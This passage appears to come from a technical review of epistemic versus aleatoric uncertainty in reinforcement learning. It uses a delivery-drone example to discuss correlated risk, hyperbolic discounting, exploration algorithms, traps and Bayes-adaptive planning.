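For a given average risk, a known rate therefore gives the lowest chance of survival. The highest possible chance is 0.99, since $(1-q)^n$ is never more than $1-q$, and the all-or-nothing field attains it. When the gust rate is unknown, the correlation between the outcomes of any two passes is only about 0.01, but over 100 passes this dependence raises the chance of survival from 0.37 to 0.50.

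A safe pass settles the operator's doubt about the field, but it teaches the operator nothing new about gusts whose rate is already known. A run of 100 safe passes also favors the belief about the field over the belief about gusts, since it is 2.7 times as likely with the doubtful field as with gusts at a known 1%. This assumes that the hazard stays the same. If the operator switches to a drone with different electronics, the earlier passes may reveal little about the field's effect on it.

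These three beliefs are different priors, not different partitions of one prior. They agree about the first pass but give different probabilities to longer histories, so their mixture environments differ and their Bayes-optimal policies may differ too. Suppose a safe pass earns 1, a delivery by road earns 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Always taking the shortcut has a value of 0.50 with gusts at a known rate and 0.99 with the doubtful field, so the agent should use the road in the first case and the shortcut in the second.

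The difference depends on whether the same unknown affects every pass, not on whether the uncertainty is labelled "chance" or "ignorance". A modeller could describe the unknown gust rate as pure chance, using a single hypothesis in which the risk drops to $1/(100+n)$ after $n$ safe passes, and every figure in the table would stay the same. If the drone instead flies under 100 different lines and the operator has a separate 1% doubt about each field, all the uncertainty is ignorance, yet the chance of survival is again 0.37.

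Seismologists face this problem when they estimate how strongly the ground at a site will shake. They often make the ergodic assumption, which treats variation measured across many sites as variation over time at one site. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* considers a site where the main hazard is the same earthquake recurring on a single fault, and concludes that separating the two uncertainties correctly can greatly change the estimated hazard. Suppose each earthquake has a 10% chance of shaking the site hard enough to damage a building. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of damage in ten earthquakes is 65%. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about how the local ground carries the waves, which is the same every time, the probability is still 10%.

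### Many agents that share one unknown

Dependence between passes can only lower a single drone's overall chance of crashing, because a drone that has crashed can't crash again. In a fleet, however, each further crash means losing another drone.

Suppose 100 identical drones each pass under the line once, at the same time. The expected loss is one drone under each of the three beliefs, but the spread differs greatly. With gusts at a known rate, the fleet gets through intact 37% of the time and loses five or more drones 0.3% of the time. With gusts at an unknown rate, those figures are 50% and 3%. With the doubtful field, the operator has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet. Sending one drone ahead would reduce the expected loss from the field to 0.01 drones, since the operator would keep the others at home if it crashed. A scout would not reduce the risk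 to the others if the only danger were gusts at a known rate.

Whether failing together is worse depends on what the operator needs. TU Delft's textbook chapter *System Reliability* distinguishes series systems, which fail if any component fails, from parallel systems, which fail only if all do. Positive dependence between components makes a parallel system more likely to fail and a series system less likely to fail. A $k$-out-of-$n$ system works as long as at least $k$ of its $n$ components do. For components with the same lifetime distribution, *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) shows that dependence redistributes reliability across the possible values of $k$.

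For the fleet, the chances that at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to all 100 drones survive add up to the expected number of survivors, which is 99 whether or not the losses are independent. So if one hazard gives a higher chance that at least $k$ drones survive for some values of $k$, it must give a lower chance for others. The doubtful field gives better odds than gusts at a known rate if the operator needs at least 97 drones to survive, but worse odds if 96 are enough.

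Randomness in shared conditions can have the same effect as ignorance of them. *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description* (2011) considers components that fail independently once common conditions such as temperature and pressure are given. Averaging over those conditions makes the failures dependent, which the paper calls "Bayes-dependence". The formula is the same whether the conditions are random or merely unknown. A storm could destroy a whole fleet just as the magnetic field could, but the weather may be different tomorrow, while the field will remain a hazard until somebody discovers it.

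Nuclear engineers call a similar effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when they estimate the failure rate of several identical parts from the same data, because an estimate that is too low for one part is too low for all of them. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps with the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail. The correct figure is 1.8 in 10,000. A 2013 draft of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* requires analysts to include the correlation's effect on their risk results or justify neglecting it.

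Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who defined the two uncertainties, also studied a basic problem in structural reliability, in which a structure fails if the load on it exceeds its resistance. Li and colleagues work through a version where both quantities are normally distributed. Resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability of failure is then 0.0027, but this probability is itself uncertain if the means and standard deviations are only estimates.

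Suppose the builder in this example makes 1,000 structures from the same new alloy, each under its own load. If resistance varies independently between structures with a standard deviation of 10, the builder should expect about 3 failures and would rarely see more than 7. Now suppose the standard deviation between structures is 6, and the builder's uncertainty about the alloy's mean resistance has a standard deviation of 8. Each structure's failure probability is still 0.0027, because $6^2+8^2=10^2$. But if the mean resistance is 50, about 1 structure in 63,000 will fail. If it is 34, two standard deviations lower, the builder should expect 26 of the 1,000 to fail.

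### Unknown hazard rates and discounting

The chance of survival can also serve as a discount on future rewards, since an agent should weight each reward by the probability that it survives to collect it. The hazard rate is the risk per unit of time for an agent that has survived so far. If it is a known constant $\lambda$, the weight of a reward at time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is the usual discount $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma=e^{-\lambda}$. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes ordinary discounting as consistent with a belief in a known, constant risk.

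Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that the weights follow a different curve if the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose the agent's belief about $\lambda$ is an exponential distribution with mean $k$. Averaging the survival chance over that belief gives

$$s(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting, which many experiments have found in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. With $k=0.01$, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.37 if the agent knows that the rate is 0.01. The weight is higher because, as with the drone, an agent that survives until $t$ lowers its estimate of the hazard rate to $k/(1+kt)$.

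The expected lifetime is infinite under this belief, because the agent gives some weight to hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. A steady reward that never ends would therefore have infinite value, and Fedus and colleagues restrict their theory to episodes in which values stay finite.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as the delay grows. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers 1 million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, yet would choose 1.1 million in 366 days over 1 million in 365. Exponential discounting cannot produce both choices, since each extra day reduces the value by the same factor. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k=0.2$ per day, 1.1 million tomorrow is worth 0.92 million today, which is less than the immediate million, but a year ahead the larger sum is worth about 10% more than the smaller one.

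An agent that doesn't know the hazard rate has no reason to change its mind on day 365. If the offer still stands, its estimate of the hazard has fallen from 20% to about 0.3% a day, so it should wait for the larger sum. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model fails to explain people who plan to be patient and then give in, because it predicts that they will become more patient as the date approaches. They attribute such reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. The objection also matters for artificial agents, because one that restarts the hyperbolic curve every day would take the smaller sum on day 365, ignoring what it should have learned from a year without mishap.

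Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's result to reinforcement learning. They show that a policy's hyperbolically discounted value in a safe environment equals its undiscounted value in one that draws a hidden hazard rate from the exponential distribution at the start of each episode. Standard learning algorithms rely on a single discount factor, so Fedus and colleagues train an agent to estimate values for many factors at once and combine them using

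$$\frac{1}{1+kt}=\int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\gamma^{1/k-1}\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma.$$

They tested this in Pathworld, where an agent makes one choice among paths. Path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and ends in a reward of $i$, and the hidden hazard rate averages 0.05 per step. The expected reward is $i/(1+0.05\,i^2)$, which is highest for paths 4 and 5. An agent that assumed the rate was exactly 0.05 would choose path 3. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while those using a single discount factor had errors between 0.57 and 2.81.

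The advantage of hyperbolic discounting depends on the agent's belief about the hazard. When Fedus and colleagues gave the agent a $k$ of half the true value, its error rose to 0.81, worse than that of the best single discount factor. When they drew the hazard rate from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.24, compared with 0.27 for the best single discount factor.

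They also added the method to Rainbow, an established learning algorithm, and improved its results on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one did about as well, so the improvement seems to come from the extra learning signal. It is not evidence that hyperbolic discounting handles hazards better. The agent also restarts the discount curve at each state, so it does not lower its estimate of the hazard as it survives. This makes no difference in Pathworld, because the agent chooses only once.

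*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers the broader family of gamma-distributed beliefs about the hazard rate. With shape parameter $\alpha$ and mean $k$, the discount function is $(1+kt/\alpha)^{-\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives Sozou's hyperbola, and as $\alpha$ grows, the belief narrows around $k$ and the curve approaches the exponential. *Why wait?* (2026), a review of decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, contrasts uncertainty about the hazard rate with uncertainty about how fast a reward will grow. A wide spread of possible hazard rates makes the discount rate fall with delay, so long waits reduce a reward's value less. Uncertain growth reduces the effective reward, which further discounts waiting.

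## Exploration: when ignorance is worth reducing

Exploring means taking an action that looks worse than another in the hope of learning something from it. It can therefore help only when some of the uncertainty is epistemic, as with the magnetic field around the power line. When the rate of gusts is already known, the remaining uncertainty about them is due to chance, and exploring can't reduce it.

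Suppose the delivery drone's road route is on time on half of all days, while its river route has a 45% chance of being on time on the first day. If that 45% is pure chance, independent from day to day, each river flight loses an average of 0.05 on-time deliveries and brings no later benefit, however many days remain. Now suppose the river route is on time on either 90% or 30% of days, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The chance on the first day is still 45%, but one flight is now informative. If the parcel arrives on time, the estimate for the next day rises to 60%, and the drone gains an average of 0.1 on-time deliveries a day by staying with the river. If it is late, the estimate falls to 33%, and the drone goes back to the road. The trial loses an average of 0.05 on-time deliveries on the first day and gains an average of 0.045 on every later day, so the gains exceed the loss within two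 more days.

The agent's prediction for the next step is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from that prediction alone whether exploring is worthwhile. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* that when an agent is unsure which of several models is correct, averaging them gives predictions that look random, even if every model is deterministic. They say that provably efficient learning algorithms use only the epistemic uncertainty to decide when to explore.

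A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since it acts the same way however its uncertainty is divided between them. But computing a Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, and most practical algorithms instead use an explicit description of what the agent doesn't know. Their behavior depends on what the modeller includes in that description.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

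An optimistic agent acts as if the world were as good as its evidence allows. The standard example is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed for MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It works in episodes:

1. For each action in each state, the agent computes its average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
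2. It puts a margin of error around these estimates. The set of all MDPs within the margins is its confidence set.
3. It finds the MDP in this set with the highest attainable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it returns to the first step.

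If the agent has tried an action $N$ times in a state by step $t$, the margins for its mean reward and its transition probabilities are

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. With one state, two actions, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the reward margin is 0.22 after 1,000 tries and 0.11 after 4,000.

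If the optimistic model is right, the agent collects the high reward the model predicted. If it is wrong, the results shrink the confidence set, and the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake. The confidence margins depend on how often the agent has tried an action, not on how much the results varied, so the incentive to explore an action falls just as fast when its reward depends on a coin toss as when its reward is fixed.

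An agent that uses posterior sampling draws a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and plans as if that hypothesis were true, rather than planning for the best plausible one. It follows the plan for a while, updates the weights and draws again. If the good-river and bad-river hypotheses start with equal weight, the drone takes the river after its first draw with probability 0.5. After one late river flight, the weight of the good-river hypothesis is 0.125, so the drone takes the river after the next draw with probability 0.125.

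*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains intuitively why this works. The weight of the true hypothesis never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the policy that is actually best. The agent also eventually draws any false hypothesis that predicts better results, tests the prediction, and finds it wrong. It stops exploring once nearly all the weight is on hypotheses under which the same policy is best, even if the results remain random.

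### The diameter as the price of a mistake

Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)},$$

where $D$ is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every problem. For any algorithm, and any sufficiently large $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$, some MDP forces an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. The two bounds grow with $T$ at the same rate, apart from a logarithm, but differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$ and a large constant.

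With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the constant keeps the upper bound on regret above $T$ until about 12 billion steps. An agent can't lose more than 1 per step on average, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then. The lower bound at 12 billion steps is about 70,000.

The diameter enters the regret bound because an exploring agent may land in what Jaksch and colleagues call a "bad part" of the MDP and need up to $D$ steps to get out. In their proof, the values of two states in the optimistic model never differ by more than $D$, because the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward on each. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore adds at most about $D$ times its size to the regret. These errors shrink as $\sqrt{S/N}$, and adding them up over all states, actions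 and steps gives $S\sqrt{AT}$, which the proof multiplies by $D$.

If a crash grounds a drone for 30 days, $D$ is at least 30, and the bound allows for 30 lost days even though most of the drone's mistakes only delay one parcel. Kosoy finds such bounds unsatisfactory because the worst mistake determines the entire guarantee. Kosoy calls serious but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps", since they act like traps over short periods.

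When some state is unreachable, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Some optimistic algorithms, including UCRL2, then keep exploring to find a way to reach that state. Fruit and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi task with 500 states, 100 of them unreachable. UCRL's regret grew linearly with time, while their own algorithm, TUCRL, learned the task. TUCRL's bound replaces $D$ with the diameter of the part of the MDP where the agent can move freely.

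TUCRL cannot determine which states are unreachable. Once it has tried an action in some state more than $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times, it assumes that the action cannot lead from that state to any unvisited state. Because this threshold rises with $t$, the agent periodically drops this assumption, explores for an episode and loses some reward.

Fruit and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, one action leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step, and another earns an average of 1/2. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent should stop trying the first action. But it can't tell from a long run of failures whether $\varepsilon$ is zero or just tiny, so it has to keep giving up reward to reduce its uncertainty. No algorithm can both find the better state in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ whenever it is reachable and keep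 its regret logarithmic in $T$ when it is not.

Posterior sampling has a similar weakness. Its known bounds for this setting grow with the largest difference in total reward between two starting states in any MDP the prior allows. Fruit and colleagues show in an example that this difference is very likely infinite for most continuous priors, so the bounds may not hold unless the designer builds a limit into the prior.

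### Rewarding the agent for uncertainty

Another approach makes epistemic uncertainty part of the reward. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measures this uncertainty by how much the hypotheses disagree about the result of an action. One of its measures is the variance of the expected result across hypotheses. The other is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures unpredictability, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the drone's chance of being on time by the river is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The averaged prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.68 bits. The difference, about 0.3 bits, is what the drone can expect to learn from one flight. If the chance were known to be 0.6, the difference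 would be zero.

The algorithm combines the uncertainty about transitions, $\mathcal{E}_T$, and about rewards, $\mathcal{E}_R$, into one number, $\mathcal{E} = \eta(\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_T}+\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_R})$, where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. It then plans with the reward

$$(1-P)\,\hat r + P\,\mathcal{E},\qquad P = \mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max},$$

in which $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty, usually the one under the prior. At first $P$ is 1 and the agent ignores its reward estimates. When the uncertainty has fallen to a quarter of its maximum, the estimated reward has a weight of 3/4. Many optimistic algorithms instead add a bonus to $\hat r$, and Ma and Lee argue that this can mislead the agent while $\hat r$ is itself unreliable. After each observation, the agent updates its belief and plans again in the MDP with averaged transition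 probabilities. It doesn't foresee what it will learn, as a Bayes-optimal agent would, so the uncertainty term has to supply the motive for exploring.

For rewards with a fixed upper limit, Ma and Lee prove that the total regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This matches the known lower bound once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$, which is a million steps for 10 states, 10 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. They also limit the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and again up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

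$$\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

These two bounds are for a version that measures uncertainty by counting visits. To extend them to a Bayesian agent, Ma and Lee require a prior that meets two conditions. The epistemic uncertainty must fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, and the agent's predictions must either stay close to the observed averages or differ from the truth only by a statistical error and a separate bias due to the prior. For the near-optimal rates, one constant must also limit that bias everywhere, and the reward the prior predicts must be bounded. The common pairing of a Dirichlet prior for the transitions with a normal prior for the mean reward meets these requirements. In their experiments, however, Ma and Lee use a normal-gamma prior for rewards, and they show that a step of the proof can fail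 for this prior when the environment is almost deterministic.

These bounds do not include the diameter and hold in any finite MDP, even one with traps, because Ma and Lee compare the agent at each step with the best policy from the state the agent has already reached. Jaksch and colleagues instead compare their agent with the path the best policy would have taken, and they warn that the two comparisons can differ greatly.

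In the experiments, EUBRL explored efficiently. The Chain test has five states in a row, with a large reward at the far end and actions that sometimes have the opposite effect. Over 1,000 steps, EUBRL collected an average reward of 3,473, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for an agent that plans in the averaged MDP without any reward for uncertainty. A method that adds a variance bonus to the reward got 3,465, a difference from EUBRL that is within the margin of error. In Loop, a deterministic test where the best reward lies at the end of one of two circuits, EUBRL scored 395, posterior sampling 377 and the agent with no reward for uncertainty 233. EUBRL's advantage was larger in bigger problems. In a noisy version of DeepSea, a grid with a single treasure in the far corner, a variant of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

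### Noise that looks like ignorance

Measuring epistemic uncertainty is much harder when an agent learns from images, and many designers have used prediction error as a substitute. An agent rewarded for prediction error will seek out whatever it predicts badly, including things that nobody could predict, such as a television showing random pictures. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

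More data doesn't remove the attraction, because even with a perfect model, the agent's expected reward equals the entropy of the noise. An agent that rewards itself for entropy never stops tossing a coin that turns out to be fair. After 1,000 tosses, the next toss still has 1 bit of entropy, but it offers only about 0.0007 bits of information about the coin's bias.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested several remedies on a simulated car in a valley. They gave the car an extra control that froze it in place and showed it random numbers instead of its true position and speed. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the car visited in training.

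| Method | What the agent gets an exploration reward for | Regions visited without the noise control | Regions visited with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDF | Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| LPM | A fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |

With the noise control, the agent that sought prediction error mostly stood still. Disagreement among an ensemble of models, which measures epistemic uncertainty, did much better. Hou and colleagues' method, LPM, trains a second network to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update, and rewards the agent for the reduction in error. They prove under simplifying assumptions that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but its lead over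 the ensemble was small compared with the variation among the five runs, and without noise it explored less than the ensemble.

AMA comes from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which describes directly estimating epistemic uncertainty in high-dimensional data as an unsolved problem. AMA instead subtracts an estimate of the noise. In the car experiment, AMA explored poorly even without noise. One possible explanation is that early in training, the network's noise estimate includes some of its own error, so subtracting it removes some of the epistemic uncertainty that should have driven exploration.

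A noisy television wastes an agent's time, but some other sources of noise are dangerous. If a drone treats the gusts under the power line as a pattern it could learn, it will keep going back to study them, and each pass carries a 1% chance of a crash.

### Ignorance that looks like noise

The opposite error, mistaking ignorance for noise, makes an agent stop learning too soon. Suppose the drone treats the river's 45% as pure chance when deliveries by river would be on time on 90% of days. It takes the road every day and loses an average of 0.4 on-time deliveries a day for as long as it flies. Because it never flies by the river, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. An operator could find this error harder to notice than mistaking noise for ignorance, which produces a long record of failing to learn.

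Ma and Lee prove a version of this for their algorithm. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, and its prior gives it high confidence in false beliefs about them. The prior leaves so little epistemic uncertainty that, with high probability, the agent keeps choosing the worse action for an unbounded number of steps. Their general guarantees don't apply because either this prior violates the conditions or the scaling factor $\eta$ is too small for it.

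Both errors change the mixture environment, so they would mislead even a Bayes-optimal agent. The drone mistakenly avoids the river because its model redraws the river's quality at random each day. A model that drew the quality at random once and then kept it fixed would do no harm.

### How curiosity can destroy an agent

So far exploration has cost only time or reward. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that explores enough to succeed in every possible environment will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to. They consider all environments with computable probabilities, including those in which mistakes are permanent. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$ and with probability 1,

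$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy from then on and $V^*_\nu$ is the best attainable value. This is a modest demand. It compares the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent stuck in a trap can satisfy it.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". It says that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent no longer has recurring, recognizable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left unable to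 destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated" because an agent that can still act freely in a dangerous world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often if it has endless opportunities to do so. Suppose it tried some plan only finitely often. Then some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out and has to do well there too, so it must try again. This holds even for a plan that has a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent on each attempt. The probability of surviving $n$ attempts is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

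One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough up would fly. It seemed very unlikely, but only jumping would settle the question. To satisfy a guarantee that covers every hypothesis, however improbable, an agent would have to jump. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time, including one that uses posterior sampling.

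The result depends on requiring success in each environment separately, and on a class broad enough that every untried plan leads to very high reward in some environment. A Bayes-optimal agent weights these environments by their probability and may decide that an untried plan isn't worth testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown day and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the day will never come. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with a value of 0.59. But if the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the day is still to come drops to 1/103. Another trial would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

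### Bayesian paranoia and the cost of finding out

An agent that weighs its hypotheses can also be too timid. Kosoy imagines one whose prior makes it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. The hypothesis is simple, so many priors would give it a noticeable weight. The agent never lifts the arm and so never learns that nothing would have happened. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia".

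Suppose the drone gets a reward of 0.5 a day by the road and 0.55 by the river, but gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis that flying by the river ends all its rewards for good. The river is then worth $0.55(1-w)$ a day in expectation, so the drone won't try it if $w$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. A longer horizon ordinarily makes a trial more attractive, but it doesn't help here, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain. Staying on the road is Bayes-optimal given the drone's prior, but if the hypothesis is false, the drone misses out on 0.05 a day forever.

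Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of what people mean by rationality, and notes that optimism has a good track record. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. But their success is weak evidence that the next experiment is safe, since nobody would be here to observe the result if an earlier one had destroyed the world.

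Kosoy proposes that an agent be optimistic where it would lose little by resolving its uncertainty and pessimistic where it would lose a lot, because optimism everywhere "fails miserably" when there are traps. The drone should assume that an untried river route is fast, since a mistake would only make one parcel late, but that the magnetic field is deadly, since flying into it could destroy the drone. If the operator can measure the field from a distance, the uncertainty can be resolved without risking the drone and no longer justifies staying away. Kosoy claims only that the rule may be a good enough approximation, not that it is Bayes-optimal.

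Luis and colleagues built an algorithm with a parameter that makes it either seek or avoid epistemic uncertainty. They set it to seek uncertain outcomes when the agent can explore, and to avoid them when the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. In the second case the agent can't resolve any of its uncertainty, so pessimism also follows from Kosoy's rule. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that can act, because the agent may not know how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a drone with no hypothesis about magnetic fields would treat the first pass under the power line as a low-risk experiment.

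## Bayesian planning and aversion to risk

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate rule about when to explore, because it compares whole plans and accounts for what it would learn from each. To find the agent's policy, a planner has to represent what the agent might come to believe. The standard way to do this is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff formulated in 2002. It makes the agent's belief part of the state.

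### Turning ignorance into chance

Suppose the delivery drone flies with a full battery, and the probability that the battery will be full again the next morning is unknown. The drone can store its belief about this probability as two counts, one for full mornings and one for low ones. If all probabilities seem equally plausible at the start, both counts begin at 1. After eight such flights, six of which were followed by a full battery the next morning, the counts are 7 and 3. The estimated probability of a full battery the morning after the next such flight is 7/10.

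The state now consists of the battery's charge and the two counts, and a flight has two possible results:

$$(\text{full};\,7,3)\ \to\ \begin{cases}(\text{full};\,8,3) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (\text{low};\,7,4) & \text{with probability } 0.3\end{cases}$$

A full battery raises the estimate to 8/11, or 0.73, and a low one reduces it to 7/11, or 0.64. In general, let $n(s,a,s')$ be the number of times action $a$ has led from state $s$ to state $s'$, plus the starting count. The transition probability is

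$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a,n)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x} n(s,a,x)},$$

and the agent adds 1 to $n(s,a,s')$ when it sees that transition.

The planner knows all of these probabilities in advance. The drone still doesn't know how its battery behaves, but the larger MDP represents this ignorance as ordinary chance about which state comes next. The larger MDP is the mixture environment with the agent's experience included in the state, so its best attainable value is $V(\zeta^*,\gamma)$ under every partition. Its drawback is its size, since in an MDP with 10 states, a fixed sequence of 10 actions can produce up to ten billion histories.

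*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) applies the same idea to agents that train in a limited number of situations and then have to act in new ones. It models the new situation as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part. Here, the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in. One is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode and stays the same until the episode ends.

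Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In every training zoo the map is the better choice, because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it should peek. The Bayes-optimal action can therefore be suboptimal under every individual hypothesis.

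Ghosh and colleagues also tested agents that guess the label of an image until they get it right and lose 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard learning algorithm settled on one label per image and repeated it forever, even when it was wrong. The Bayes-optimal policy tries the most likely label first and rules out each one that proves wrong. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the labels' probabilities. If an image has two possible labels, with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, the Bayes-optimal policy averages 0.36 wrong guesses and the best memoryless policy averages 0.96. An agent that keeps repeating the likelier label never finishes 36% of the time.

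Because using the exact epistemic POMDP is usually infeasible, Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. They compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not.

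### An average over the prior

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true MDP is a random draw from the prior, the optimal policy in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected return in the new situation. This condition is hard to meet for an agent with limited computing power, which can use only hypotheses that it can feasibly simulate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that such an agent cannot assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, especially if that environment contains other agents.

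Even when the prior includes the true hypothesis, Bayes-optimality guarantees little about how well a policy does under that hypothesis. If every hypothesis has some weight, a policy that does better than the Bayes-optimal one under one hypothesis must do worse under another, since otherwise its average would be higher. This property, called Pareto optimality, is a weak guarantee. For example, always pressing the left button in the two-button panel is Pareto-optimal, but it earns nothing if the right button is the one that works.

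### Why traps make planning hard

Bayes-optimality is well defined whether or not there are traps, but traps make it much harder to compute. Kosoy notes in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that without traps, posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality as the horizon grows, in time polynomial in the size of an explicit list of MDPs. If there are traps, an agent using posterior sampling will almost certainly enter one, because it eventually draws a hypothesis under which entering the trap looks like the best action.

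*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that with traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. No fast algorithm is likely to solve this problem in general, because one could exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

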